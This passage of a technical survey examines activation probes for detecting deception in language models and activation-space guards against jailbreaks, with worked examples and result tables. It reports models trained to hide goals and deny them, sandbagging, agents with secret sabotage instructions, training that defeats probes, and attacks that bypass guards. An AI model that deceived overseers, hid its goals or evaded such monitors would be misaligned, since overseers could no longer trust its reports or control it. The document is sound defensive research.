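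*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Qwen 2.5 models and on versions that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a probe had to tell the two kinds apart. Accuracy was near chance in the 1.5B models, 70% to 80% in the larger Qwen models, and above 90% in the 7B reasoning model. The study also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. Probes kept working through about 20 rounds of this in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

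A hundred rounds may find fewer than a hundred separate features. Suppose deception raises each of two numbers by 1, and both also vary for unrelated reasons, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 2. Logistic regression gives the less noisy number more weight, here four times as much, so the probe's direction is (4, 1) scaled to length one. Removing it leaves only the direction at right angles, (−1, 4). The honest and deceptive averages still differ along that direction by (−1 + 4)/√17, or about 0.73, so a second probe will work.

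If the experimenter had removed the difference between the averages, (1, 1), one round would have made them equal and left logistic regression with nothing to use. The number of rounds therefore depends on how the experimenter chooses each direction. In principle, this works for any two classes, although subtypes of deception may remain readable, as weapons and fraud did in the first section's example.

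The directions could also be redundant copies of one signal. A model might encode the fact that an argument is for a wrong answer in many parts of the residual stream, and each round would remove a little of that signal. Or the directions could be separate features that all differ between the two kinds of argument, such as confidence, vocabulary and factual accuracy. Boxo and colleagues describe the directions as distinct, but we cannot tell from the number of rounds which explanation is right. There would be better evidence that they are distinct if different directions detected different kinds of lie, or if removing one left the others unchanged in later layers. The second test is the standard that Wollschläger and colleagues set for refusal directions.

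Either explanation is good for a guard, because removing one direction would not stop it from detecting deception, whereas ablating the refusal direction defeats a guard that reads only that direction. But if a signal remains after dozens of directions are removed, a proof cannot treat the other dimensions as irrelevant. The counts also come from models that argued for wrong answers on request, which Boxo and colleagues acknowledge may not be true deception.

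Kumar counted dimensions differently, by limiting probes to the directions along which the activations vary most. In the four Gemma models, AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with only the top direction, and between 0.91 and 0.99 with the top five. These results show only that the direction useful for detecting deception is not the one with the most variation. They do not support Kumar's conclusion that the idea of a single deception direction is "decisively rejected", because a linear probe on the full activation also uses just one direction, and those probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

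Kumar's tests on different kinds of deception are stronger evidence against a single direction. The table gives AUROC in Gemma 3 27B for probes trained on one kind and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on statements that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
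| Statements that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Each probe is almost perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and mostly poor on the other kinds. Choosing the layer that works best on the test data, rather than on the training data, did not help.

A value of 0.147 means that the probe still ranks the statements by something related to deception, but in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 1 − 0.147, or 0.853. Someone would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that the scores should be reversed.

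### Tests of generality

The large public benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers six scenarios, including both lies told on instruction and lies learned in fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that two types of detector, including activation probes, performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten test sets from this benchmark and from the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with the standard pair of instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best general-purpose probe had a mean of 0.721, and choosing the best of a group of specialised probes for each test set gave 0.797. The standard probe scored 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies, but only 0.374 on a set where the model contradicts known facts under pressure. A probe trained on instructions about lying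 under pressure scored 0.697 on the latter set.

The 0.797 is optimistic because it comes from choosing the best probes after seeing the results. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that an operator who knows the type of deception in advance can often pick a better probe than the standard one. Probes trained directly on each type outperformed all of these by a larger margin, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations contain the information needed to detect deception, but training on instructed honesty and dishonesty often finds the wrong direction.

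Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a small subspace contains a better direction. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They built the subspace by adding one direction at a time from the 100 along which the role-play activations varied most, always choosing the one that most improved the result on labelled examples of the new kind of deception. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-play.

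Between 8 and 15 directions were enough on average. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. This seems to be the best evidence that deception has a fairly compact description that applies across situations. But the search selected a different set for each test, and only five directions appeared in more than one set. It also needed labelled examples of the deception it was meant to detect.

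Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose directions without such labels. They gave a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest along each direction and used it to rate whether the contrast was likely to carry over to new situations. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Probes can also fail when the style of the text changes. Kumar had models reply in styles such as those of a pirate, a child or a poet. In the 27B model, probes trained on plain replies fell to chance on these. Training on four of the styles fixed this, raising the average AUROC on four others to 0.983.

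### Lies that a model learned in training

When a model is instructed to lie, a probe might detect the instruction rather than the lie. To avoid this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One of them behaves as though its user is a woman. When it translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine verb forms, but if the user asks, it replies that it has no information about their gender.

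These models reason in writing before they answer, so Cooney and colleagues could keep only the cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks. The better of their two base models assumed the trained gender in 78% of unfamiliar situations where gender mattered. They surveyed seven earlier families of such models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A probe that seems to fail on one of those models may be right, because the model may not represent its statement as false.

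The results below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The follow-up probe reads the activation as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
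| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the learned lies, but the comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie. The probes failed partly because of their thresholds. The first probe in the table still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the learned lies, so its scores contained some information that the threshold did not use.

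Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. In most of them, the model gives an answer and then says, truthfully or falsely, whether that answer was accurate. Anyone can check the label from the transcript without knowing what the model believes.

The experimenters tested the probes on agents that carried out computer tasks, some of which also had a secret instruction to do something harmful. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On two collections of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, had 0.977 and 0.976. Actions before the sabotage began counted as harmless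 even when the agent had the secret instruction, so the probes probably were not just detecting that instruction.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a false denial of a goal the model had from a true denial of one it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models and as low as 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. These figures are not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above. A simpler method, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a false answer, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the largest probe.

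Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2% when a free user asked the same question, although the model's weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who asked about hidden goals while posing as a free user would then learn very little.

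Results from Kimi K3, the largest model tested, also count against a simple linear description. On one collection of tasks, a combination of linear probes from several layers scored 0.89, while two probes that combine information across layers and tokens in more complex ways scored 0.98. In the largest models of the other two families, the different kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other.

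### Probes after reinforcement learning

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an output earns a reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects deception probes. Jayabahu reports that they found the mean AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, even though the training never penalised the probe's score. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

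Attackers can also fool harmfulness probes, but they do so by optimising inputs against them. It is more worrying when a probe's accuracy falls below chance without such optimisation, because this could mean that models learn to hide what they know just by learning to deceive.

Jayabahu offers another explanation, which resembles the earlier problem with negation. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either one, and testing it on more of them, however many, would not show which it had learned.

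The earlier example also applies here if the first number stands for the true bit and the second for the required answer. When the bit is 1, the activation is (1, 1) with an ally and (1, −1) with a rival. When the bit is 0, it is (−1, −1) with an ally and (−1, 1) with a rival. A probe with weights 0.4 and 0.6 scores an ally's activations 1 when the bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, which is the right order. It scores a rival's activations −0.2 and 0.2, which is the reverse. Its AUROC for truth is therefore 1 with allies and 0 with rivals, even though the first number still encodes the true bit.

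The required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so an ally-trained probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer.

To separate the two, Jayabahu trained new probes on conversations with both allies and rivals. The model answered in letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting the next letter. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit at the final layer, on conversations with rivals that were not in the training data.

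| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could still read the truth in every case. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

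A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against copying. But three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive only rivals failed in this version, so it has no equivalent of the main result.

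Several of Jayabahu's other hypotheses failed. In Llama, reinforcement learning and instructions to deceive at first seemed to affect the probe differently, but in other models the difference disappeared from the main measurement once Jayabahu compared pairs that behaved the same way. Neither a model's rate of deception nor the confidence of its answers predicted which ally-trained probes would reverse.

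Validation on honest conversations did not predict how well a probe worked on conversations with rivals either. For one instruction given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same set of conversations with rivals, the probe built from conversations with that instruction had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe built from conversations with a different instruction had an AUROC of 0.986.

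Jayabahu did not test the models of Taufeeque and colleagues, so the explanation may not apply to them. The experiments show that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has stopped representing the truth. Being able to read the truth from a model also does not give control over the model. In the Gemma model from the table's first row, adding the direction of the probe trained on both kinds of conversation made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful at the strengths tested.

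### What a guard could specify as deception

Properties of a linear probe are easy to prove, but whether the activations it flags indicate deception depends on the labels used to train it.

The most promising labels are for statements that contradict something earlier in the model's context, as in the termite case and most of FIBS. Anyone with the transcript can check these labels, and a guard could use them to look for an agent that misreports what it has just done. This would cover much of what an operator worries about, but not an agent that omits an important fact or misleads with true statements.

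Hidden goals are harder to specify because the transcript does not show whether the model has them. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing for them is circular. To label a denial as a lie, the experimenter must already know what the model believes, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. The test sets therefore contain only lies that some other method can find. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can help an auditor look for problems but cannot support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

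The claim that probes detect intent to mislead has the weakest support. The probes meant to detect it learned from prompts that told the model to be deceptive, and Kumar's probes scored correct answers to such prompts as highly as lies. A guardrail certified using these probes might flag an actor's script and miss a lie that no one asked for.

None of the experiments sets an upper limit on how many dimensions a region needs to contain every kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars found that 8 to 15 directions were enough to detect one new kind of deception at a time in one model, which is already more than a grid can handle. An operator who wants a probe for a new kind of lie also needs labelled examples of it, and can't get them from a model that no one has yet caught lying.

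## Guards that define a safe region in activation space

The first section's example ended with three kinds of harmful request around a harmless average of (1, 1, 0). Weapons requests were at (3, 1, 0), fraud requests at (1, 3, 0) and requests in cipher at (0, 0, 0). No single linear probe could separate all three from the harmless average, but three linear tests together can. Suppose a guard requires the first number to be at most 2, the second to be at most 2, and their sum to be at least 1. Harmless requests meet all three conditions. Weapons requests fail the first, fraud requests fail the second, and cipher requests fail the third.

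The points that pass all the tests form a triangle when plotted by their first two numbers. A region bounded by flat faces is called a polytope, and each linear test adds one face. Because this guard defines what is safe, it can catch a kind of harm missing from the training data if it falls outside the region. But none of these tests uses the third number, so a harmful request at (1, 1, 5) would pass.

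### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned a region of this kind from examples. Their Safety Polytope counts an activation h as safe if

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

where K is the number of faces, φₖ gives the direction of face k and ξₖ its threshold. The function f is a small trained network that takes weighted sums of the activation's entries and sets negative results to zero. It turns each activation into 16,384 features. The faces are flat in the space of these features but can bend in the original activation space.

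The training data need only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Each safe example adds a penalty for every face that it violates or comes too close to. The procedure assigns each unsafe example to one face, usually the one it already violates most, and adds a penalty unless the example violates that face by a margin. It reassigns some examples at random so that a few faces don't end up with all of them. In the main experiments the labels apply to whole replies, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful reply count as unsafe.

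The idea of a safe region with flat faces comes from the theory of constrained decision problems. In that theory, if each way of behaving is described by its expected total of certain features over time, the safe ones form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Chen and colleagues use a polytope for single activations, which the theory does not cover.

When an activation at layer 20 falls outside the region, the guard searches for the nearest activation inside, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the activation's entries. In the example, this would move a weapons request from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0). In practice, the guard takes 100 gradient steps to reduce a weighted sum of the distance moved and the remaining violation, so the activation may still end up outside the region. If the violation has a weight below 1 in the example, the weapons request does not move, because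 each unit of movement adds more to the sum than it removes.

For each model, Chen and colleagues trained the guard on the three most effective of eight attack methods. They tested it on all eight and on Adaptive Attack, a stronger method that they kept out of training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Average of nine attacks, before | Average of nine attacks, after | Adaptive Attack, before | Adaptive Attack, after |
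|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 12.92 | 0.26 | 60 | 2 |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77 | 3.25 | 100 | 14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than 0.1 points. In Qwen2, nearly all of the remaining 11.81% attack success rate comes from Adaptive Attack, since the other eight attacks succeed 0.8% of the time on average. An attacker who knows about the guard would use Adaptive Attack.

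In Llama-2, an ordinary neural classifier of the same size distinguished safe from unsafe activations with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But when Chen and colleagues steered with the classifier, an attack that optimises a suffix still succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the polytope. A good detector can therefore be poor at steering activations, as Torop and colleagues found for steering vectors.

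The results for Ministral need some caution because many attacks produced incoherent steered replies, which count as successful defences in the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler guard that writes "Sorry" whenever the polytope flags a token. This cut Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must exclude many activations from ordinary exam questions.

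### What the number of faces suggests about harm

Adding faces helped up to a point. With 20 faces, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, and results for the other two models levelled off at about 30 faces. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies in 14 categories of harm, also stopped improving at about 30 faces. In Ministral it rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40. Many faces stayed unused because the training examples rarely violated them. Some of the others specialised without any category labels. One responded mainly to sexual content and another to bullying.

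A region can have more faces than dimensions, as a 30-sided polygon does. But 30 faces can depend on at most 30 directions in the 16,384-dimensional feature space, and moving a point along any of the other 16,354 changes none of the tests. So 20 to 30 scores were enough for a guard against these attacks.

The description is less compact in terms of the original activations, because each score can depend on every feature, and each feature on every entry of the activation. In Ministral, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time on average when the guard steered with faces that were flat in the original space, compared with 1.7% when it used the features. The plateau may also reflect the training method, which left many faces unused, rather than the structure of harm.

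Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, reported far fewer faces. They trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category, using features from a sparse autoencoder, again with 16,384 entries. In Qwen3.5 9B, their method chose two faces for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies between 94.9% and 99.0%. They consider this suggestive evidence that each category has a low-dimensional linear boundary.

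The evidence is weaker than it looks. The method clusters the harmful activations, picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score and starts with one face per cluster. A silhouette score compares clusters with each other, so the method can't sensibly return fewer than two. Two faces were also not always the most accurate choice. For child abuse in Qwen2 1.5B, two faces reached 83.3% accuracy, while five faces with random starting directions reached 93.1%.

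A single polytope for all 14 categories had 36 faces and an accuracy of 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues replaced each face with a cone that flags activations within some angle of its axis. (These cones are regions of activations, unlike the concept cones described earlier, which are families of directions.) Accuracy rose to 95.6%. Nine of the 36 cones widened to 90 degrees, where a cone is a flat face. Curvature seems to help only a little here, but Uehara and colleagues did not test their constraints against attacks.

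A guard may need more directions to stop harmful replies if it must also avoid refusing prompts that already get safe replies. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared interventions on three models and two sets of prompts. Adding a refusal direction reduced attack success to zero in all six combinations, but the models then refused 92.7% to 100% of the prompts that had originally received safe replies. The paper's own method sorts activations into 800 learned patterns and edits only those whose pattern is associated with harmful replies. In Qwen3 8B on one of the prompt sets, it cut attack success from 87.3% to 30.6%, while refusals of the prompts with originally safe replies rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. The number of patterns was fixed in advance, so the result does not show how many a selective guard needs.

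### Barrier functions

A polytope test uses an activation's position but not how fast it is approaching the boundary. Control engineers use barrier functions to take this into account. A barrier function b gives each state a score that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller keeps the score from becoming negative by limiting how fast it may fall:

rate of change of b ≥ −αb

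for some positive constant α. With α = 0.5, a score of 4 may fall by at most 2 per unit of time, and a score of 1 by at most 0.5. A score of zero may not fall at all, and a score of −2 has to rise by at least 1. For b to be a *control* barrier function, some available control action must be able to satisfy the condition in every state.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply this to language models with a method called BarrierSteer. They learn the barriers from labelled activations, but each barrier is a five-layer neural network, so the boundary can curve even in the original activation space. They treat the change v in the activation since the previous token as its velocity. If the new activation has a negative score, they look for the velocity u closest to v that satisfies the barrier condition. With one barrier, the solution is

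u = v + max(0, −(∇b · v + αb)) ∇b / ‖∇b‖²

where ∇b is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The guard then adds u to the previous activation.

In the opening example, the first number has a limit of 2, so b is 2 minus that number. Suppose the previous activation is (1, 1, 0) and the model's next one is (3, 1, 0). The score is then −1, the velocity is (2, 0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0, 0). With α = 0.01, the default in the main experiments, u is (−0.01, 0, 0) and the corrected activation is (0.99, 1, 0), so the guard has cancelled the move towards the harmful side. The formula needs no repeated optimisation, so steering a token in Qwen2 1.5B takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the Safety Polytope.

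To enforce several barriers at once, Tran and colleagues combine them into one smooth function:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

The combined barrier B is never higher than the lowest individual score, so if B is zero or higher, every individual score is too. With κ = 10, scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give a B of about 0.098. Two scores of 0.05 give −0.019, so the combined barrier can reject an activation that passes every separate test. A larger κ makes such cases rarer.

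Because barriers can be combined, they can be trained separately. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 risk categories and tested them on Qwen2 1.5B with new prompts from every category. Without steering, 22.8% of replies were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, which suggests that the categories have a lot in common. All 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. Using 14 linear probes instead of neural networks reduced it to 2.9%, which is most of the improvement.

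The main comparison used 320 harmful behaviours for training and 80 others for testing. The "standard" columns are averages over nine attack methods, and all figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Standard, no guard | Standard, Safety Polytope | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no guard | Adaptive, Safety Polytope | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
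| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The Safety Polytope does much worse here than in its original evaluation. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues divided attack strings between training and testing, so the same harmful behaviour could appear in both. Another is that researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

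BarrierSteer raised refusals of harmless prompts by at most four percentage points, and MMLU scores hardly changed. But Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The Safety Polytope and two fixed-direction methods caused almost the same drop, so the cause may be something the implementations share. With stronger steering (α = 1), adaptive attacks on Qwen2 succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 76.9% of harmless prompts and its MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

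### What BarrierSteer's theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth. It also assumes that, near the current token, the activation changes smoothly and its difference from the previous activation approximates its velocity well. Under these assumptions, the corrected velocity satisfies the barrier condition for B. An activation inside the region then stays there locally, and if an activation is outside, its violation shrinks exponentially.

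The barriers are smooth by construction. The assumption about velocity is harder to defend, because a model moves from token to token in jumps. For example, if the state is a single number x and the barrier is b = 1 − x², the safe region runs from −1 to 1. If the previous value is −0.5 and the model's next value is 3, the barrier's value at 3 is −8 and its gradient is −6. With α = 0.75, the condition requires a velocity of −1 or lower. The guard therefore moves the state to −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which is past the other end of the safe region. The correction meets the condition at x = 3, where the guard calculated it, but the step is too long given how the barrier curves.

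A small α avoids this overshoot but makes recovery slow. At α = 0.01, the condition only requires a violation to shrink by about 1% per token, which would leave about 37% of it after 100 tokens. The good results at this setting probably come mostly from cancelling moves towards the harmful side, as in the earlier example.

The theorem also omits any limit on how strongly the controller can act, although this limit is the hardest part of most control problems. BarrierSteer assumes that the guard can move the activation exactly as specified. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, some correction will satisfy the condition, but the condition does not ensure that the text stays coherent. The theorem does not model how the transformer then computes the next token's activation.

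### Forecasting harm with backward reachability

In the aircraft example, the backward reachable tube contained the states that would lead to a collision. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* uses a method called BRT-Align to estimate a similar set for language models, containing the activations that will lead to an offensive reply if nobody intervenes.

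The method starts from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. At each token, the score ℓ is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, so a negative score means "offensive". The value V is the lowest score from the current token to the end of the reply. If the scores in a four-token reply are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, V is −0.1 at the first token. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm while the text is still inoffensive.

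A simpler version learns only the score at the end of the reply. It approximates a backward reachable set, the states that lead to failure at one particular time, whereas the tube covers failure at any time up to the end. In the example the final score is 0.2, so the simpler version would treat the reply as safe.

Since a grid over activations is infeasible, BRT-Align trains a neural network to estimate V, working backwards from the end of each reply. While the model is writing, the guard intervenes only when the estimate is at or below a threshold. It then samples random changes to the activation within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest estimated value.

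On Llama-2 7B, the monitor flagged 98.5% of offensive replies and passed 75.0% of the others. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. In this comparison, the Safety Polytope flagged every offensive reply but passed only 0.5% of the others. Across five models, BRT-Align raised its first correct alarm between the 7th and 12th token on average. These averages do not show how far ahead of the offensive words the alarm came.

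On prompts that had led to offensive replies, steering with BRT-Align made between 54% (Falcon 7B) and 85% (Qwen2 1.5B) of the new replies inoffensive, compared with 12% to 40% for the Safety Polytope. The replies also became less related to their prompts, especially in Ministral. The changes were not always small, although the method aims to disturb the model as little as possible. In Qwen2, the search radius was 100, while the longest activation at the layer used had length 80.

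### A guarantee about a score is not a guarantee about harm

If a guard kept V positive for a whole reply, and the estimate of V were exact, the tweet classifier would never label the text offensive. But the guard would still allow a polite, accurate recipe for a poison. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* acknowledges that its experiments cover only offensive language and that harm takes many other forms.

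The evaluation cannot expose the classifier's mistakes either, because the same classifier labels steered replies as safe or unsafe. In one example, Llama-2 without steering continued a prompt with a description of sexual violence. With steering, it generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". This counts as an improvement because it removes the offensive language, which is all the score measures.

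Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and that it concerns activations rather than text. On Gemma 2, no standard attack got past BarrierSteer, but adaptive attacks succeeded 53% of the time. There are two possible explanations, and a valid proof of the theorem rules out neither. The harmful replies may have come from activations that the barriers scored as safe, or the corrections may have failed to keep the activations inside the region.

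Steering can make errors in the score worse. BRT-Align tries many altered activations and keeps the one that scores best, so it tends to pick points where the network overestimates safety. Some of these points may be far from any activation in the training data, where the network's estimate has little support.

### Why a few directions do not form a complete state

A safe-set calculation needs a closed state, meaning that the state's current value and the control action together determine its next value. An aircraft's position isn't a closed state, because two planes in the same place can have different speeds. An activation's component along a harmfulness direction may not be closed either, because activations with the same component could differ in other ways that affect its next value.

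Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is the harm score, and the reply is harmful when it exceeds 2. At each token, the first number moves to the end and the other two move one place left. Starting from (0, 0, 3), the harm score is 0, then 0, then 3. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it stays at 0. The two activations have the same harm score for the first two tokens, but only one leads to harm. Predicting harm therefore requires all three numbers, even though the harm score is enough to label the current state.

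The general rule is easy to state for a linear system, in which the next activation is Ah for some matrix A. If the harm score is w · h, the next score is

w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h

The current score determines the next one only if Aᵀw is a multiple of w. Otherwise the state must also include the component along Aᵀw, and predicting that component may require the one along AᵀAᵀw, and so on until a new direction is a linear combination of those already included. This might take only one direction or all 4,096, and the accuracy of a probe along w does not indicate how many are needed.

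A transformer is not linear, but some evidence already suggests that the relevant components are not closed, meaning that their next values also depend on other parts of the activation. Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful at its last token, and mainly by whether the model refused a few tokens later. The directions separating these groups were nearly perpendicular. Predicting the later refusal component therefore requires information from outside the refusal direction at the earlier token. An experimenter could test closure directly by predicting the next value of a few components, first from those components alone and then from the whole activation. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison.

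In BRT-Align, a low-dimensional label does not make the safe-set problem low-dimensional. The label is a single number, the probability of offensive language, but the value function is a network that takes the whole activation at layer 20 as input. That activation has 4,096 entries in Llama-2 7B, and the network's first layer has 16,384 units.

Even the whole activation doesn't contain everything that determines the next one. As the paper explains, the exact state is the key–value cache, which stores the model's results for every earlier token at every layer. In Llama-2 7B, the cache grows by 262,144 numbers per token, so it holds about 131 million after 500 tokens. BRT-Align instead uses only the latest token's activation, which the paper calls a "partially observable" abstraction. Two conversations could have the same activation at layer 20 but continue differently because their caches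 differ. The network has to give both the same value, so that value must be wrong for at least one of them. Some of its false alarms may come from this loss of information and others from imperfect training, and the reported error rates don't separate the two.

Although each label in these experiments was a single number, the resulting calculation used thousands of dimensions. The experiments did not test a value function restricted to a small subspace, so they do not prove that a few directions would fail.

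V is a single number, but computing it requires knowing how the full state will develop. The calculation reduces to one number only at the end, so the reduction saves no computation. If a monitor had the exact V for an unsteered reply, it would need nothing else. The exact V never falls from one token to the next, because the lowest score over the rest of the reply cannot drop as the rest gets shorter, so a positive value stays positive.

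The first section mentioned the alternative of treating the omitted coordinates as a disturbance, but this may not give a useful guarantee even when the disturbance is bounded. Suppose the disturbance can raise the harm score by up to 3 at each token, and the score's limit is 2. A conversation that starts at −10 could then exceed the limit after five tokens. Over a long enough reply, no starting score is safe unless the guard can lower the score as fast as the disturbance raises it. A useful guarantee would require proving a much tighter bound on the disturbance, and that proof would have to account for the thousands of coordinates that the reduction was supposed to remove. A proof about a classifier's output at a single moment avoids this problem because it does not have to predict the next activation.

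## Formal proofs about guardrail classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers to recognise toxic text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1 8B. For each classifier, they built a region around the activations of known toxic records and tried to prove that the classifier flags every point in it. This region defines what a classifier has to catch, unlike the safe regions used for steering.

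A proof about the whole classifier would have to follow a prompt through every layer of a transformer. Exact solvers are too slow for that. Faster methods calculate limits on each layer's output, but they lose precision at every layer until the final limits are too wide to be useful. Kezins and colleagues therefore verify only the last step, in which the classifier converts its final activation x into a score between 0 and 1:

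score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier is a linear probe that computes z = w · x + b, with weights w and offset b, and then applies a function σ that maps z to a score between 0 and 1. Since σ always increases with z, the point with the lowest z also has the lowest score.

### Checking a box at its worst corner

Suppose the region is a box in which each entry xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Each entry contributes its own term to z, so the lowest z comes from minimising every term separately:

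z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The score is lowest at the corner of the box where each entry with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each entry with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the score there is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and the box contains all points whose first number is between 1 and 3 and whose second is between 0 and 1. The worst corner is (1, 1), where z is 2 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box is certified. If the second number can go up to 3, the worst corner is (1, 3), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails.

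A proof can fail even when the classifier catches every harmful prompt. Suppose the known harmful activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their values of z are 2, 1 and 3, so the classifier flags all of them. The smallest upright box around them is the wider of the two boxes above. The proof fails for this box because it includes (1, 3), which the classifier does not flag, although no harmful prompt lies there.

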